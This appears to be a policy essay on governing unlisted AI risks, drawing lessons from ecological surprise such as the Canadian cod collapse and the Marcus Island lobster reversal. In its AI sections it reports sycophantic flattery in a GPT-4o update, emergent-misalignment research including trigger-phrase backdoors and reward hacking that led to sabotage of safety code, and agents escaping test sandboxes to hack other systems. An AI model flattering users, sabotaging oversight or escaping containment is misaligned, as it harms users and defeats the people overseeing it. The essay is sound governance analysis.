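# Lessons from Ecological Surprise for Governing AI Risks That No Register Lists

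## What a risk register is and what ecologists mean by surprise

A risk register is a list of named risks, each with an assessment, an owner and a planned response. Companies and government agencies keep them, and much of the oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) relies on similar lists. Developers and regulators name a danger, test for it and decide in advance what to do if it appears. Some AI systems have still failed in ways that were not on any list. For about fifty years, ecologists have studied lakes, forests, rivers and fisheries that behaved in ways their managers did not expect, and have tried ways of managing them that do not depend on foreseeing everything. Whether this work could help the people who oversee AI depends first on what a register can do and what ecologists mean by surprise.

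### What a register holds

ISO's *Risk management* (2021), the final draft of a vocabulary from the International Organization for Standardization, defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", where an effect is any deviation from the expected. It adds that an event can be something that happens though nobody expected it. The concept of risk therefore includes the unforeseen. A risk register is narrower because it lists only risks that somebody has identified. The usual definition, which the IADC Lexicon's *Risk Register* reproduces for the drilling industry, is a "record of information about identified risks".

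The contents of the line vary a little. A petroleum-industry standard in the same glossary specifies a description of the risk, the action, the responsible party, a due date and the status of the action. Quinn, Ivy and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying and Estimating Cybersecurity Risk for Enterprise Risk Management*, a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, also recommend recording the likelihood and impact of each threat. The row below is an invented example of what an AI company might write.

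| Risk | Likelihood | Impact | Owner | Planned response | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A coding agent deletes a customer's live data while following an ambiguous instruction | About 1 in 20 over the next year | High | Head of agent deployment | Require human approval for destructive commands; keep hourly backups; finish by 1 March | Active |

A row like this makes one person answerable for the problem, lets managers rank it against other rows when money is short, and sets a date, 1 March, when somebody can check whether the backups exist. The team can also use the status column to mark a row as closed. Praxis Framework's *Risk Register*, part of a project-management guide, allows this when the danger has shrunk and the team accepts what remains, when the work has moved past whatever could have caused it, or when the event has happened and the team has dealt with it.

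A risk register is limited because it covers only identified risks. According to ISO, people identify risks from historical data, theoretical analysis, expert opinion and the needs of interested parties, all of which start from something that somebody already knows or can reason out. An organisation can add a row that reads "something unforeseen" and give it an owner and a budget, but nobody can defensibly estimate its likelihood or plan a specific response to it, which is what a register entry is for.

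### Three ways for a risk to be missing

People who complain that a register missed something may mean different things. Sometimes the risk was on the list and only its probability was wrong. The "1 in 20" in the sample row, for example, could easily be off by a factor of ten. Correcting this kind of error requires more evidence and better estimation. Quinn and colleagues cover several estimation methods, including three-point estimates (a low, a likely and a high guess) and computer simulation of many possible outcomes.

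In other cases, some people knew about the risk but it never reached the register. Suppose the company's support engineers have seen the same agent report a backup as finished when it had not run, but the people who wrote the register did not ask them or did not believe them. The Canadian ecologist C. S. Holling saw this pattern in planning generally. *Adaptive Environmental Assessment and Management* (Holling, 1978), which he edited and wrote with colleagues, gives as examples the oil price rises of the 1970s and the new crop pests that appeared after insecticide had dealt with the old ones. People knew enough to anticipate both, but planners left them out of their designs and both came as surprises.

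There are also risks that nobody has conceived of. Examples have to come from the past, since anyone who can describe a present one has already conceived of it. *Resilience and Stability of Ecological Systems* (Holling, 1973) recounts one that the biologist G. E. Hutchinson reconstructed from a small crater lake in Italy. For well over a thousand years the lake stayed clear and unproductive while the land around it went from steppe to grassland to forest. Around 171 BC, the Romans built a road, the Via Cassia, which subtly altered the flow of water, and the lake began to fill with nutrients and the life that feeds on them. No Roman surveyor could have listed this danger, even by making better estimates or asking more people, because nobody had the idea of nutrient enrichment.

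An AI failure is *unlisted* if the relevant register or safety framework did not name it beforehand. (A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it does when they appear.) The term covers both risks that somebody knew about and risks that nobody had thought of. The difference matters because wider consultation can only add risks that somebody already knows or suspects. The two kinds are hard to tell apart after a failure, because somebody can usually find an old email that mentioned the risk.

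### Surprise as a relation

Ecologists define surprise in relation to expectation. Holling (1986) wrote in *The resilience of terrestrial ecosystems* that surprises occur "when perceived reality departs qualitatively from expectation". He included cases where causes prove quite unlike what people had supposed, where a system behaves in a profoundly unexpected way, and where an action has the opposite of its intended effect. Because the departure must be qualitative, a fish stock that stops reproducing is a surprise, while a catch ten per cent below forecast is an ordinary error.

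In *Ecological surprise*, Filbee-Dexter, Pittman and colleagues (2017) reviewed how ecologists had used the word "surprise" and reduced it to two conditions. Informed people must have an expectation about how an ecosystem will behave, and its behaviour must deviate substantially from that expectation.

On this definition, surprise depends on what somebody expected of a system, so a lake or a fish stock cannot be surprising by itself. Random swings do not surprise an ecologist who regards randomness as part of nature. A new species from a deep-sea cruise does not surprise people who know those waters, because they expect to find new species there. Robert Paine's 1966 demonstration that a single species can shape a whole community did surprise ecologists, most of whom had thought communities consisted of many parts of similar importance. Events can also become less surprising as ecologists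 learn more. Filbee-Dexter and colleagues remark that ecologists have learned enough about fertilised lakes that a sudden takeover by algae should no longer astonish them.

When the cod stock of eastern Canada collapsed in the early 1990s, it surprised some of the people who knew the fishery but not others. Many of those involved in running it had thought cod could withstand heavier fishing, because of what they had seen of the impact of foreign fleets, long records of the stock falling and recovering, and trust in their usual methods. Many fishers, and many scientists who monitored the stock, were not surprised. They had warned about the growth of offshore fishing and the falling catch per unit of effort, which meant that boats were working harder to catch the same amount of fish. Filbee-Dexter and colleagues take this account from a sociological study of the official stock assessments from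 1977 to 1990, so it is probably not just hindsight.

Managers then closed the fishery and expected the cod to recover quickly, but they did not. Invertebrates had come to dominate the ecosystem, and feedbacks in this new state kept young cod from replenishing the stock. The collapse affected the livelihoods of 35,000 fishers and plant workers and cost $200 million a year in revenue.

This definition may be too loose, since almost any event surprises somebody. Some ecologists therefore reserve the word for cases that contradict the clear expectations of an experienced biologist. Others separate strict surprises, which nobody foresaw, from events that a particular community didn't expect. I don't think either approach settles the case of cod, where people disagreed partly about whose knowledge counted.

 

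The size of a surprise is also hard to measure. Filbee-Dexter and colleagues concede that ecology has no general unit of surprise, but for cod they propose using the difference between the biomass implied by the official quota and the biomass indicated by catches and surveys. Their method requires an expectation that somebody recorded as a number. A risk register is a less precise record of what an organisation officially expects could go wrong. An unlisted failure departs from that expectation even if half the staff foresaw it.

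### From resilience to surprise, 1973 to 1986

The idea grew out of Holling's work on resilience. In the 1973 paper, Holling asked ecologists to focus less on how constant populations are and more on whether they persist. One of his examples was the lake trout of Lake Michigan. The annual catch fluctuated around six million pounds from 1898 to 1940, rose noticeably for four years, and then collapsed almost to nothing by the 1950s. The likely trigger was the sea lamprey, a parasitic fish that had spread through the Great Lakes after the Welland Canal was built. Holling thought the lamprey mattered less than the decades of fishing before it. The fishing had reduced the population's ability to withstand shocks, with no obvious sign of trouble, so something else would have caused the collapse if the lamprey had not.

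Nobody can rerun Lake Michigan's history to check that last claim. Pollution also complicates the evidence, although Lake Erie's herring crashed in the early 1920s, before the worst of the pollution. But the practical conclusion does not depend on one lake. Holling wrote that managers should assume future events will be unexpected and build systems that can absorb them in whatever form they come, which takes much less foresight than predicting them.

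The 1978 book turned this into advice for planners. It began with a workshop in 1974 and was developed at the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA), a research institute in Austria. The book was the first to use the term "adaptive management", which means managing in a way designed to produce learning. Holling and Sundstrom (2015) recall in *Adaptive Management, a Personal History* that the word "adaptive" came to Holling on a flight over Managua, soon after he had read that survivors of the city's earthquake got more help from their extended families than from the city's formal facilities.

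One of the twelve "myths" that Holling and his co-authors attacked was the belief that an assessment should consider every possible impact of a project. They asked instead what a plan should look like when nobody can foresee most of its effects. They granted that the older approach of keeping well away from known limits works for something like an aircraft bolt, where engineers can define the stresses and make failure extremely rare. A risk register suits bolts for the same reason. Both work less well for ecosystems, because the limits move, partly in response to management.

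Holling's 1986 essay, which has "local surprise" in its subtitle, was one of sixteen that IIASA's *Sustainable Development* project commissioned on the environment and economic development. By then he had widened his subject from ecosystems to include their managers. He wrote that surprise concerns the people who try to understand and use nature as much as nature itself.

### Two senses of resilience

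The word "resilience" has caused confusion ever since, because people use it for two properties that can conflict. *Engineering Resilience versus Ecological Resilience* (Holling, 1996) gave them separate names. Engineering resilience is how firmly a system resists disturbance and how fast it returns to its steady state. Ecological resilience is how much disturbance a system can absorb before it shifts to a different way of working. Holling was interested in ecological resilience, and this is what he means by "resilience" without an adjective.

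A catamaran, for example, has high engineering resilience because it sits flat on the water and quickly levels itself after a small wave. But if it tips far enough, it turns over and is then just as stable upside down as it was upright. A keelboat with heavy ballast leans in every gust and looks much less secure, but it has more ecological resilience because it can right itself after a squall has laid its mast on the water.

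Managers can routinely observe how quickly an ecosystem recovers from small disturbances, but it is much harder to learn safely how large a disturbance it can withstand. In 1973 Holling suggested measuring this second property, resilience, by the range of conditions from which a system still recovers, and by how much the forces acting on it would have to change before it no longer did. He admitted that either measure would require an immense amount of knowledge. Managers are therefore likely to improve the speed of recovery, which they can observe, and to learn about resilience late.

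African grasslands show the harm this can do. Wild herds once grazed them in short, intense bursts, which kept a balance between productive grasses and deep-rooted ones that survive drought. Ranchers replaced the bursts with steady, moderate grazing by cattle. The productive grasses took over and output rose. Then came a drought that the old mixture would have survived, and woody shrubs replaced the grass. Holling concluded that "short-term success in stabilizing production leads to long-term surprise".

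Holling also looked for counterexamples and found one in birds and mammals, which flourish even though they hold their body temperature within a narrow band close to the lethal limit. He compared the range of internal temperatures that different animals can survive. It was about 40 degrees Celsius for cold-blooded land animals, 30 for cold-blooded water animals and 20 for warm-blooded ones, and he took this as confirmation that tight control shrinks tolerance. These groups differ in many ways besides how steady their temperature is, so the figures illustrate his claim more than they test it. The success of mammals also suggests that a system can lose resilience in one tightly controlled part and still do well if the rest of it makes up for the loss.

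### Why managed systems are the ones to compare

A managed system is an ecosystem that people deliberately harvest, regulate or restore, together with those people. Wild ecosystems also surprise ecologists, but no one's policy is at stake. A fisheries agency sets a quota, monitors surveys and catches, and has to explain itself when the stock falls. An AI developer is in a comparable position. It trains and releases a model, monitors test results and user reports, and has to answer to customers and regulators when something goes wrong. This comparison concerns the managers' position and doesn't assume that a language model resembles an ecosystem.

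Managers can also cause the surprise themselves while their indicators look good. In the 1950s and 1960s, foresters in eastern Canada sprayed insecticide against the spruce budworm, a caterpillar that strips conifers. The spraying worked by the measure they cared about. Trees kept more of their needles and lived longer, and the pulp and paper industry survived and built more mills. But moderate infestation persisted, and partly protected foliage spread evenly over larger areas. Holling judged that by the early 1970s the forest and the economy that relied on it were vulnerable to a worse outbreak than anyone had experienced, and that preventing it took ever more vigilance and control.

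## How AI oversight lists risks, and failures the lists missed

By late 2026, a company training one of the most capable AI models could consult several public texts on identifying its risks. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of such models to assess and mitigate systemic risks (roughly, large-scale harms from the most advanced capabilities). One way to comply is to follow a voluntary Code of Practice, and the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* is an unofficial copy of the relevant part. California's SB 53, available in the AGORA database as *California SB 53* (2025), is a law that binds developers directly. NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) is the central part of a voluntary framework from the US standards institute.

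The table's thresholds are based on the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, a rough measure of its scale. CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.

| Text | Whom it covers | Dangers it names |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Signatories with the most advanced models, which the AI Act presumes to include any trained with more than 10^25 operations | CBRN attacks or accidents; loss of control; cyber offence; harmful manipulation |
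| SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, with most duties falling on those with revenue above $500 million a year | Expert-level help with a CBRN weapon; a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight; evading the control of the developer or user |
| NIST framework | Any organisation that chooses to use it | None, only qualities to evaluate, such as safety, security, privacy and fairness |

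### Looking for dangers that nobody named

Signatories of the EU Code must assess the four risks in the table and also compile their own list. They start from five broad types: risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The drafters' examples include major accidents, public mental health and the concentration of power. Signatories must also consider past incidents and near misses, relevant information from the European Commission's AI Office, and an open-ended catalogue of 37 possible sources of risk. The catalogue includes a tendency to collude with other AI systems and the number of users.

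A candidate risk stays on the list only if it is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, would have a significant impact on the EU market and could spread at scale. These conditions keep the work manageable, but they also limit in advance which surprises count. A harmful behavior that weak models share with strong ones may fall outside the Code, however many people it affects.

Signatories must also carry out open-ended testing "with a view to identifying unexpected behaviours, capability boundaries, or emergent properties". But this testing is part of analysing each risk they have already identified, so its purpose is to understand, say, cyber offence better. If testers find something unrelated, the provider should take it into account when it next compiles its list, but nobody has to test the model for dangers outside the list.

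The Code makes some allowance for error when signatories judge whether a risk is acceptable. They must add a safety margin that accounts for factors such as capability gains after testing, tests that fail to draw out everything a model can do, and the historical accuracy of similar assessments. They must judge the overall systemic risk as well as each item. Making a beam thicker than the calculations require protects against some errors that nobody has thought of, and a generous safety margin could work the same way here. Each signatory decides how large its margin should be and must justify that choice to the AI Office.

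In a statement published with the Code, the independent experts who chaired the drafting warned that staff at the regulator, the AI Office, had so many urgent deadlines that "it is nobody's job" to scan the frontier of AI development and think about what it means for the Office's work. They proposed a foresight unit to do this. They also wanted regular updates to the chapter, perhaps every two years, with emergency updates in rare cases.

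SB 53 involves no comparable search. Large developers must publish a framework for managing "catastrophic risk". AGORA's copy of the law defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from a single incident of one of the three kinds in the table. A court might treat a danger as foreseeable if specialists knew about it, even if the developer never asked them. But the definition excludes dangers nobody has conceived of and harm that builds up through many small incidents.

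The law requires developers to review their frameworks at least once a year. From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must also recommend each year whether to update the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer, which determine the companies the law covers. This yearly review does not include the definition of catastrophic risk, so the state has no regular process for checking whether the law covers the right dangers.

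NIST's framework lists no specific dangers, and it goes furthest in telling organisations to expect unfamiliar ones. It asks them to have people and practices for taking in feedback about unanticipated impacts, and to document which risks they will not or cannot measure. Another item, which myctrl.tools' *MEASURE-3.1* reproduces, calls for staff, methods and documents to "identify and track existing, unanticipated, and emergent AI risks" based partly on how a system performs in actual use. The framework also calls for procedures to respond to and recover from a previously unknown risk once somebody has identified it. None of this is binding, and NIST is revising the text. The items describe outcomes but leave the methods open, so an organisation could hold a quarterly meeting and claim that it tracks unanticipated risks.

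### What the Commission can enforce

The AI Act's duties on general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025. The Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026, when it gained the power to investigate, order corrective measures and impose fines, according to Soares's *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (2026). The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), a summary by the law firm Wilson Sonsini. The percentage sets the maximum for any company with turnover above €500 million.

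The Commission can also demand documents and access to a model for evaluation, and can fine a company just for refusing a request for information, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. It can request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes "technical compliance dialogues" with providers as the first tool of choice, with the formal powers reserved for cases where dialogue is not enough. Most of the relevant providers have signed the Code, and Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories.

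These powers probably apply to unlisted risks only indirectly. An official can ask how a provider compiled its list, whom it consulted and what its open-ended tests found, and can object if the answers are inadequate. The official would find it much harder to fault a provider for missing a risk that nobody else had thought of.

### What the companies list for themselves

Companies' own safety frameworks are narrower than the Code. Most are based on capability thresholds, levels of ability at which the developer promises stronger safeguards. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026), a review by 29 authors led from Oxford, found that many frameworks concentrate on capabilities, such as helping to make weapons or automating AI research, and on propensities, such as deliberately underperforming in tests. Their coverage of how people deploy a model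 and what tools they connect it to is less systematic. Chin (2025) reports in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, counts three areas as matters of consensus: CBRN threats, advanced cyber threats and advanced autonomous behaviour.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, revised in April 2025, tracks biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. To be added to this list, a danger has to be plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either sudden or impossible to remedy. Severe means on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI can put dangers that do not yet meet these criteria, such as models that copy themselves or undermine safeguards, in a separate research category. Requiring a danger to be measurable is reasonable, since nobody can enforce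 a threshold without a test, but it means OpenAI cannot add an unfamiliar danger to the tracked list until somebody has built a test for it.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework covers CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, automated AI research, models that could undermine human control and, since September 2025, harmful manipulation. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy long centred on CBRN weapons and autonomous AI research. In February 2026 Anthropic replaced it with a version that relies more on periodic public reports about the risks its models pose.

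*Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, by Collman, Rogero and Brewer, shows that earlier versions of these documents differed in how they treated dangers missing from the list. In 2023 OpenAI promised a continual process for finding unknown categories of catastrophic risk "as they emerge". Google DeepMind's February 2025 text set its thresholds by analysing the "main foreseeable paths" to severe harm, and Collman, Rogero and Brewer found no acknowledgement in it that the risks people can describe will be incomplete. Anthropic's March 2025 version promised a compelling case that the company was not overlooking any threat that carried substantial risk, but it set aside the danger of highly persuasive models because the company did not yet understand it well enough.

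### A flattering update to ChatGPT

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people used each week. The new version was sycophantic. Besides flattering users, it endorsed their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse. A week later, OpenAI published *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (2025), an account of what had gone wrong.

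The update had passed the checks that OpenAI relied on for releases. Automated evaluations looked good, and in A/B tests, which compare users' reactions to different versions, the small group who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, and some were concerned about its changed tone, but they did not identify the problem as sycophancy, and OpenAI had no release test for it. Managers released the update because of the favourable results, despite the testers' unease.

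By Sunday 27 April it was clear that something was wrong. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It suspected that a new training signal, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, had contributed to the problem. Users sometimes give higher ratings to answers that agree with them, and the new signal had weakened the influence of an older one that limited flattery.

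In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma and colleagues had already reported sycophancy in five leading AI assistants and traced it partly to human raters, who tend to prefer answers that match their own views. OpenAI's published guidelines for its models already discouraged sycophancy, and some of its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance on chatbots. People inside and outside the company knew about the risk, but OpenAI had not added it to the list of things it tested before a release. Similarly, in the Canadian cod fishery, official estimates prevailed over the warnings of many fishers and monitoring scientists.

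A longer safety framework might not have helped. OpenAI had revised its framework earlier that month, but nobody could have shown that sycophancy met the framework's threshold of thousands of deaths. The EU Code, published that July, mentions public mental health among its examples. But weaker models are sycophantic too, so a provider could argue that sycophancy is not specific to the most advanced capabilities and leave it off its list of risks.

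### Emergent misalignment

Two months before the GPT-4o update, Betley, Tan and colleagues reported a stranger result in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They fine-tuned (further trained) GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asked for help with code and the assistant supplied code containing a security flaw without mentioning it. None of the examples concerned ethics, politics or the future of AI.

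The researchers then asked the model open questions on other subjects, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. It gave misaligned answers about 20 per cent of the time on eight questions they had selected. Some of these answers called for AI to enslave humans, and others gave bored users dangerous suggestions. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers. The misaligned model's rate was about 6 per cent on a wider set of questions the team had fixed in advance.

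Models that the team trained on secure code did not develop the problem, and neither did models trained on the insecure code when the user's request gave a legitimate reason for it, such as a computer security class. The insecure code was the same with or without that reason, so the code alone cannot explain the effect, and the apparent intention behind it seems to matter. The team also trained a model to write insecure code only when a particular phrase appeared in the request. On requests unrelated to coding, the model gave misaligned answers only when the phrase was present, so a tester who did not know the phrase would probably have found nothing wrong.

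The team found the effect by accident. Before publishing, they gave other researchers a long list of possible experimental results, including the real ones, and asked how surprising each would be. The respondents rated the real results as highly surprising. Few surprises come with such a record of what people expected. Ecologists usually have to reconstruct expectations after the event, when hindsight has already distorted them.

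The nearest earlier warning was *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), in which Qi and colleagues showed that further training, even on harmless data, could make a model less likely to refuse dangerous requests. The models trained on insecure code had a different problem, since they still refused many dangerous requests but gave hostile opinions that nobody had asked for.

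Other groups soon confirmed and extended the finding. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Turner, Soligo and colleagues reported rates of misaligned answers of up to 40 per cent after training models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless advice about extreme sports. They found the effect even in models as small as half a billion parameters. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang and colleagues at OpenAI linked the effect to internal features that resemble a toxic persona, and largely reversed it by training on a few hundred good examples. Betley's team published an expanded version of their paper in *Nature* in January 2026, reporting misaligned answers in as many as half of cases for some models.

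These experiments used deliberately bad data. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic came closer to ordinary conditions in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025). They gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on tasks from Anthropic's real training. The model learned to cheat, and in a separate exercise it tried to sabotage code for safety research about 12 per cent of the time.

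Emergent misalignment is about the closest case in the AI record to the Italian crater lake that a Roman road enriched with nutrients. Nobody could have listed the danger because nobody had thought of it. Misalignment in general was a familiar worry long before 2025, and the EU Code's drafters included it as a source of loss of control. But an entry that broad can cover a failure after the fact without helping anyone prevent it, since "the model becomes misaligned" would not have led anyone to inspect a dataset of faulty code.

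### Agents that left their test environments

In 2026 both Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own using software tools) had escaped test environments and hacked other systems. By mid-October the European Commission had asked both companies how they contain and test their models, according to "EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports" (The Next Web, October 2026). On 4 December Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations as soon as that month.

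Unlike the dangers in the other two cases, this one was on the lists. The EU Code requires every signatory to assess four risks, including loss of control. Its security measures include sandboxes (isolated computing environments) to reduce the chance that a model will copy itself out of the developer's control. California's legislators also listed the risk of a model evading its developer's control. The companies presumably misjudged how likely an escape was or how well their containment would hold, and better estimates and stronger barriers can address that kind of error.

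The dispute that followed was mostly about scope. Some lawyers argue that the AI Act's exemption for research puts this kind of testing beyond the Commission's reach. SB 53 has a comparable limit, because loss of control counts as a critical safety incident in its own right only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model's deception of its developer to get around controls can count without injury, but only if it demonstrates a materially greater catastrophic risk. So legislators can identify a danger correctly and still write rules that don't cover where it first appears.

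### Whether better lists would help

Collman and colleagues make the bluntest case against relying on lists. They wrote for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which is known for warning that superintelligent AI would probably be disastrous, though the article expresses only their own views. They compare AI development to walking through a minefield, where a developer should avoid the mines it can detect, get better at detecting mines, and avoid stepping on the ones it cannot yet detect. Most of the five company frameworks they reviewed made some attempt to deal with known threats, and some touched on improving detection, but provision for threats that nobody yet understands was "largely absent". They judged that even on known threats, the frameworks fell short of the basic standards of mature industries in several places.

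Their review covered versions from December 2023 to March 2025, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all revised theirs since, but one of its arguments does not depend on any version's wording. A model's abilities tend to rise together, so a model that crosses a listed threshold may well have crossed unlisted ones too. The developer then applies safeguards for the ability it detected, which may do nothing about the others. If this is right, unlisted dangers are most likely to be present when a model crosses a listed threshold. A developer could treat any crossed threshold as a reason for general caution, in addition to applying the specific safeguards it planned.

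Collman and colleagues also want developers to publish an estimate of the total risk they create, including a share for dangers that nobody has identified. Some industries set numerical limits on risk. Ziosi and colleagues cite a US aviation standard that limits the probability of failures that would prevent continued safe flight to one in a billion per flight hour. Engineers can often support such figures by breaking a machine into parts and combining the parts' failure rates. But Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, point out that this method does not suit neural networks, and that an AI system may fail in ways its designers did not anticipate.

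A number for unidentified dangers would therefore be mostly guesswork. Collman and colleagues accept this but argue that leaving such dangers out amounts to assuming they are negligible. They are right about that, though an auditor would find it hard to challenge a guess with no evidence behind it. A developer could at least report how often, after a release, it discovered something its tests had missed. The EU Code's provision on safety margins already refers to the accuracy of past assessments, so signatories have a reason to keep that record.

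Ziosi and colleagues criticise the companies less severely, and their review suggests that the difficulty has causes beyond carelessness. They sorted open problems by whether experts disagree about the answer, organisations fail to apply what experts agree on, or AI strains established risk management. They put identifying unknown risks, and events with no historical precedent, in the last group. Existing techniques assume a system with known boundaries. In a hazard and operability study, for example, engineers apply guidewords such as "no", "more" and "less" to each parameter of a process. For a pipe, they can ask what happens if there is no flow, or more flow than the design allows. A general-purpose model has no short list of parameters that engineers could work through this way.

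The review also describes how a company can miss a danger even when it assesses each release carefully. Many developers estimate marginal risk, the risk a new model adds over a baseline such as their own previous model or a competitor's. If each release adds only a little risk and then becomes the baseline for the next, the total can keep rising without any single assessment showing cause for alarm. Every entry in the register could be narrowly accurate, and the register would still give a poor picture of the overall danger.

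Wisakanto and colleagues propose a more systematic search for dangers. Their method adapts probabilistic risk assessment, which the nuclear and aerospace industries use to trace how accidents could unfold. Assessors work through a taxonomy of a system's capabilities, areas of knowledge and opportunities to act, looking for hazards associated with each instead of simply starting from the dangers people already talk about. They then estimate likelihood and severity in broad bands, often a factor of ten wide, and record their assumptions. This should help most with what the paper calls "unknown knowns", dangers hidden by blind spots in the assessment method. Sycophancy in GPT-4o fits that description fairly well. For dangers nobody could foresee, Wisakanto and colleagues recommend adaptive strategies and an ample buffer in the estimates, and concede that no current method can guarantee safety.

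Ziosi and colleagues cite earlier researchers who warn that taxonomies take a long time to develop and may convey a misleading sense of completeness. Those researchers still recommend taxonomies because they reduce blind spots and give people who must work together a shared understanding of the dangers.

Lists are useful in practice largely because people can act on a written entry. A manager can give it an owner and a deadline. An auditor can compare what the company promised with what it did, especially if the register also records its scope, assumptions, methods and each change over time, as Ziosi and colleagues recommend. Regulators need written records too. The Commission can demand the documents behind a provider's risk assessment, and SB 53 forbids large developers to make materially false or misleading statements about whether they comply with their own frameworks. A general duty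 to be careful about the unknown would give an investigator much less to check.

People can also extend a list. Collman and colleagues hold up the example of the petroleum industry, where known risks are those somebody has formally documented and unknown risks are those the institution did not expect, even if an individual did. Investigators of accidents and near misses are supposed to turn unknown risks into known ones. OpenAI did something similar after April 2025, when it said it would add sycophancy evaluations to its release process, treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a launch, and give more weight to testers' qualitative concerns. By then, about eighteen months had passed since Sharma and colleagues described sycophancy, and the faulty model had already reached the public.

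## How ecologists classify and explain surprises

Marcus and Malgas are small islands four kilometres apart on the west coast of South Africa. In the 1980s the water around them was similar in temperature, clarity and nutrients, and both lay inside a reserve for rock lobsters. At Malgas, lobsters made up about 70 per cent of the mass of bottom-dwelling life. Marcus had almost no lobsters. Mussels covered its seabed, which also held sea urchins, sea cucumbers and nearly 300 whelks per square metre. Whelks are marine snails that rock lobsters eat. Barkai and McQuaid (1988), in *Predator-Prey Role Reversal in a Marine Benthic Ecosystem*, tried to find out why lobsters had not returned to an island with so much food.

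### Lobsters eaten by their prey

The researchers first tested whether lobsters could survive in the water at Marcus by keeping eight in cages there and, for comparison, eight at Malgas. All sixteen were still alive more than nine months later. The researchers then tagged 1,000 lobsters from Malgas and released them at Marcus, where they had installed concrete blocks as shelters. Whelks attacked immediately. A lobster could escape briefly by swimming, but each time it touched the bottom several more whelks attached themselves, until their weight held it down. A week later the researchers found no live lobsters.

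Tagging might have injured the lobsters and set off the attack, so Barkai and McQuaid repeated the release five times with about 20 untagged animals. The whelks ate those too. On average, more than 300 of them killed each lobster within 15 minutes and stripped its flesh in less than an hour.

Whether lobsters eat whelks or whelks eat lobsters seems to depend on their numbers. At Malgas the lobsters keep whelks scarce. One of the whelk species they eat survives there because a bryozoan, a crust of tiny colonial animals, covers its shell and deters lobsters. In one feeding trial, a third of the whelks offered had this crust, but only 6 per cent of the 242 whelks eaten did. At Marcus, once the lobsters had gone, whelks multiplied until they could overwhelm any lobsters that arrived. The whelks feed on damaged and dying mussels but cannot attack healthy ones, so they do not exhaust their food.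 Wilcox reports in *When Snails Attack* that a 2016 survey found lobsters still abundant at Malgas and still absent from Marcus.

Biologists already knew every species involved and knew that lobsters and whelks interact. A careful planner listing the conditions for a successful release would probably have included whelks, but as lobster food. The cage test correctly showed that the water would not kill a lobster, which was the danger the researchers had designed it to detect.

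### Typologies and their uses

Researchers have proposed several typologies of surprise, which differ partly because they serve different purposes. Harvey Brooks, a scholar of technology policy, wrote *The Typology of Surprises in Technology, Institutions, and Development* (1986) for the same IIASA project as Holling's essay on surprise. As Filbee-Dexter and colleagues summarise it, Brooks distinguished unexpected single events, breaks in long-term trends, and the sudden arrival of new information in public awareness. The last kind can occur when nothing in the world has changed, because specialists may have discussed a hazard for years before politicians hear of it. This category is therefore useful mainly to people who plan for political reactions.

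In *Environmental Surprise* (1996), Robert Kates and William Clark focused more on what people had done or failed to do. They listed rare events with serious consequences, common events that escape detection or prevention, unexpected consequences of human action, and consequences that people expected but attributed to the wrong cause. The lobster release belongs with the unexpected consequences of human action. *The Paradox of the Unexpected* (2019) revisits their essay and treats ignorance as a possible resource, because an unexpected event can draw attention to a question and lead to new research.

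A different approach came out of a 1994 workshop on climate and other global changes. The Aspen Global Change Institute's *Anticipating Global Change Surprises* recounts that Senator Bill Bradley once asked a panel of atmospheric scientists, "just what kind of surprises did you have in mind?" They replied that nobody can know a surprise in advance, and then named several, including abrupt changes in ocean currents and methane from melting permafrost. Schneider, Turner and Morehouse Garriga (1998), in *Imaginable surprise in global change science*, called such cases imaginable surprises to distinguish them from strict surprises, which nobody foresees.

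The workshop also distinguished risk, where people know the possible outcomes and their probabilities, from uncertainty, where they know only the outcomes, and ignorance, where they are unaware of a possible outcome. It then divided ignorance by what sustains it. Some phenomena are inherently unpredictable, such as the detailed weather six months ahead. In other cases, a field's accepted theories do not allow for the outcome, or an organisation is unable or unwilling to consider it. Most of the examples participants proposed from their own fields involved either narrow theories or organisations whose goals or structure did not suit the problem. Only a few involved a phenomenon that was itself hard to know.

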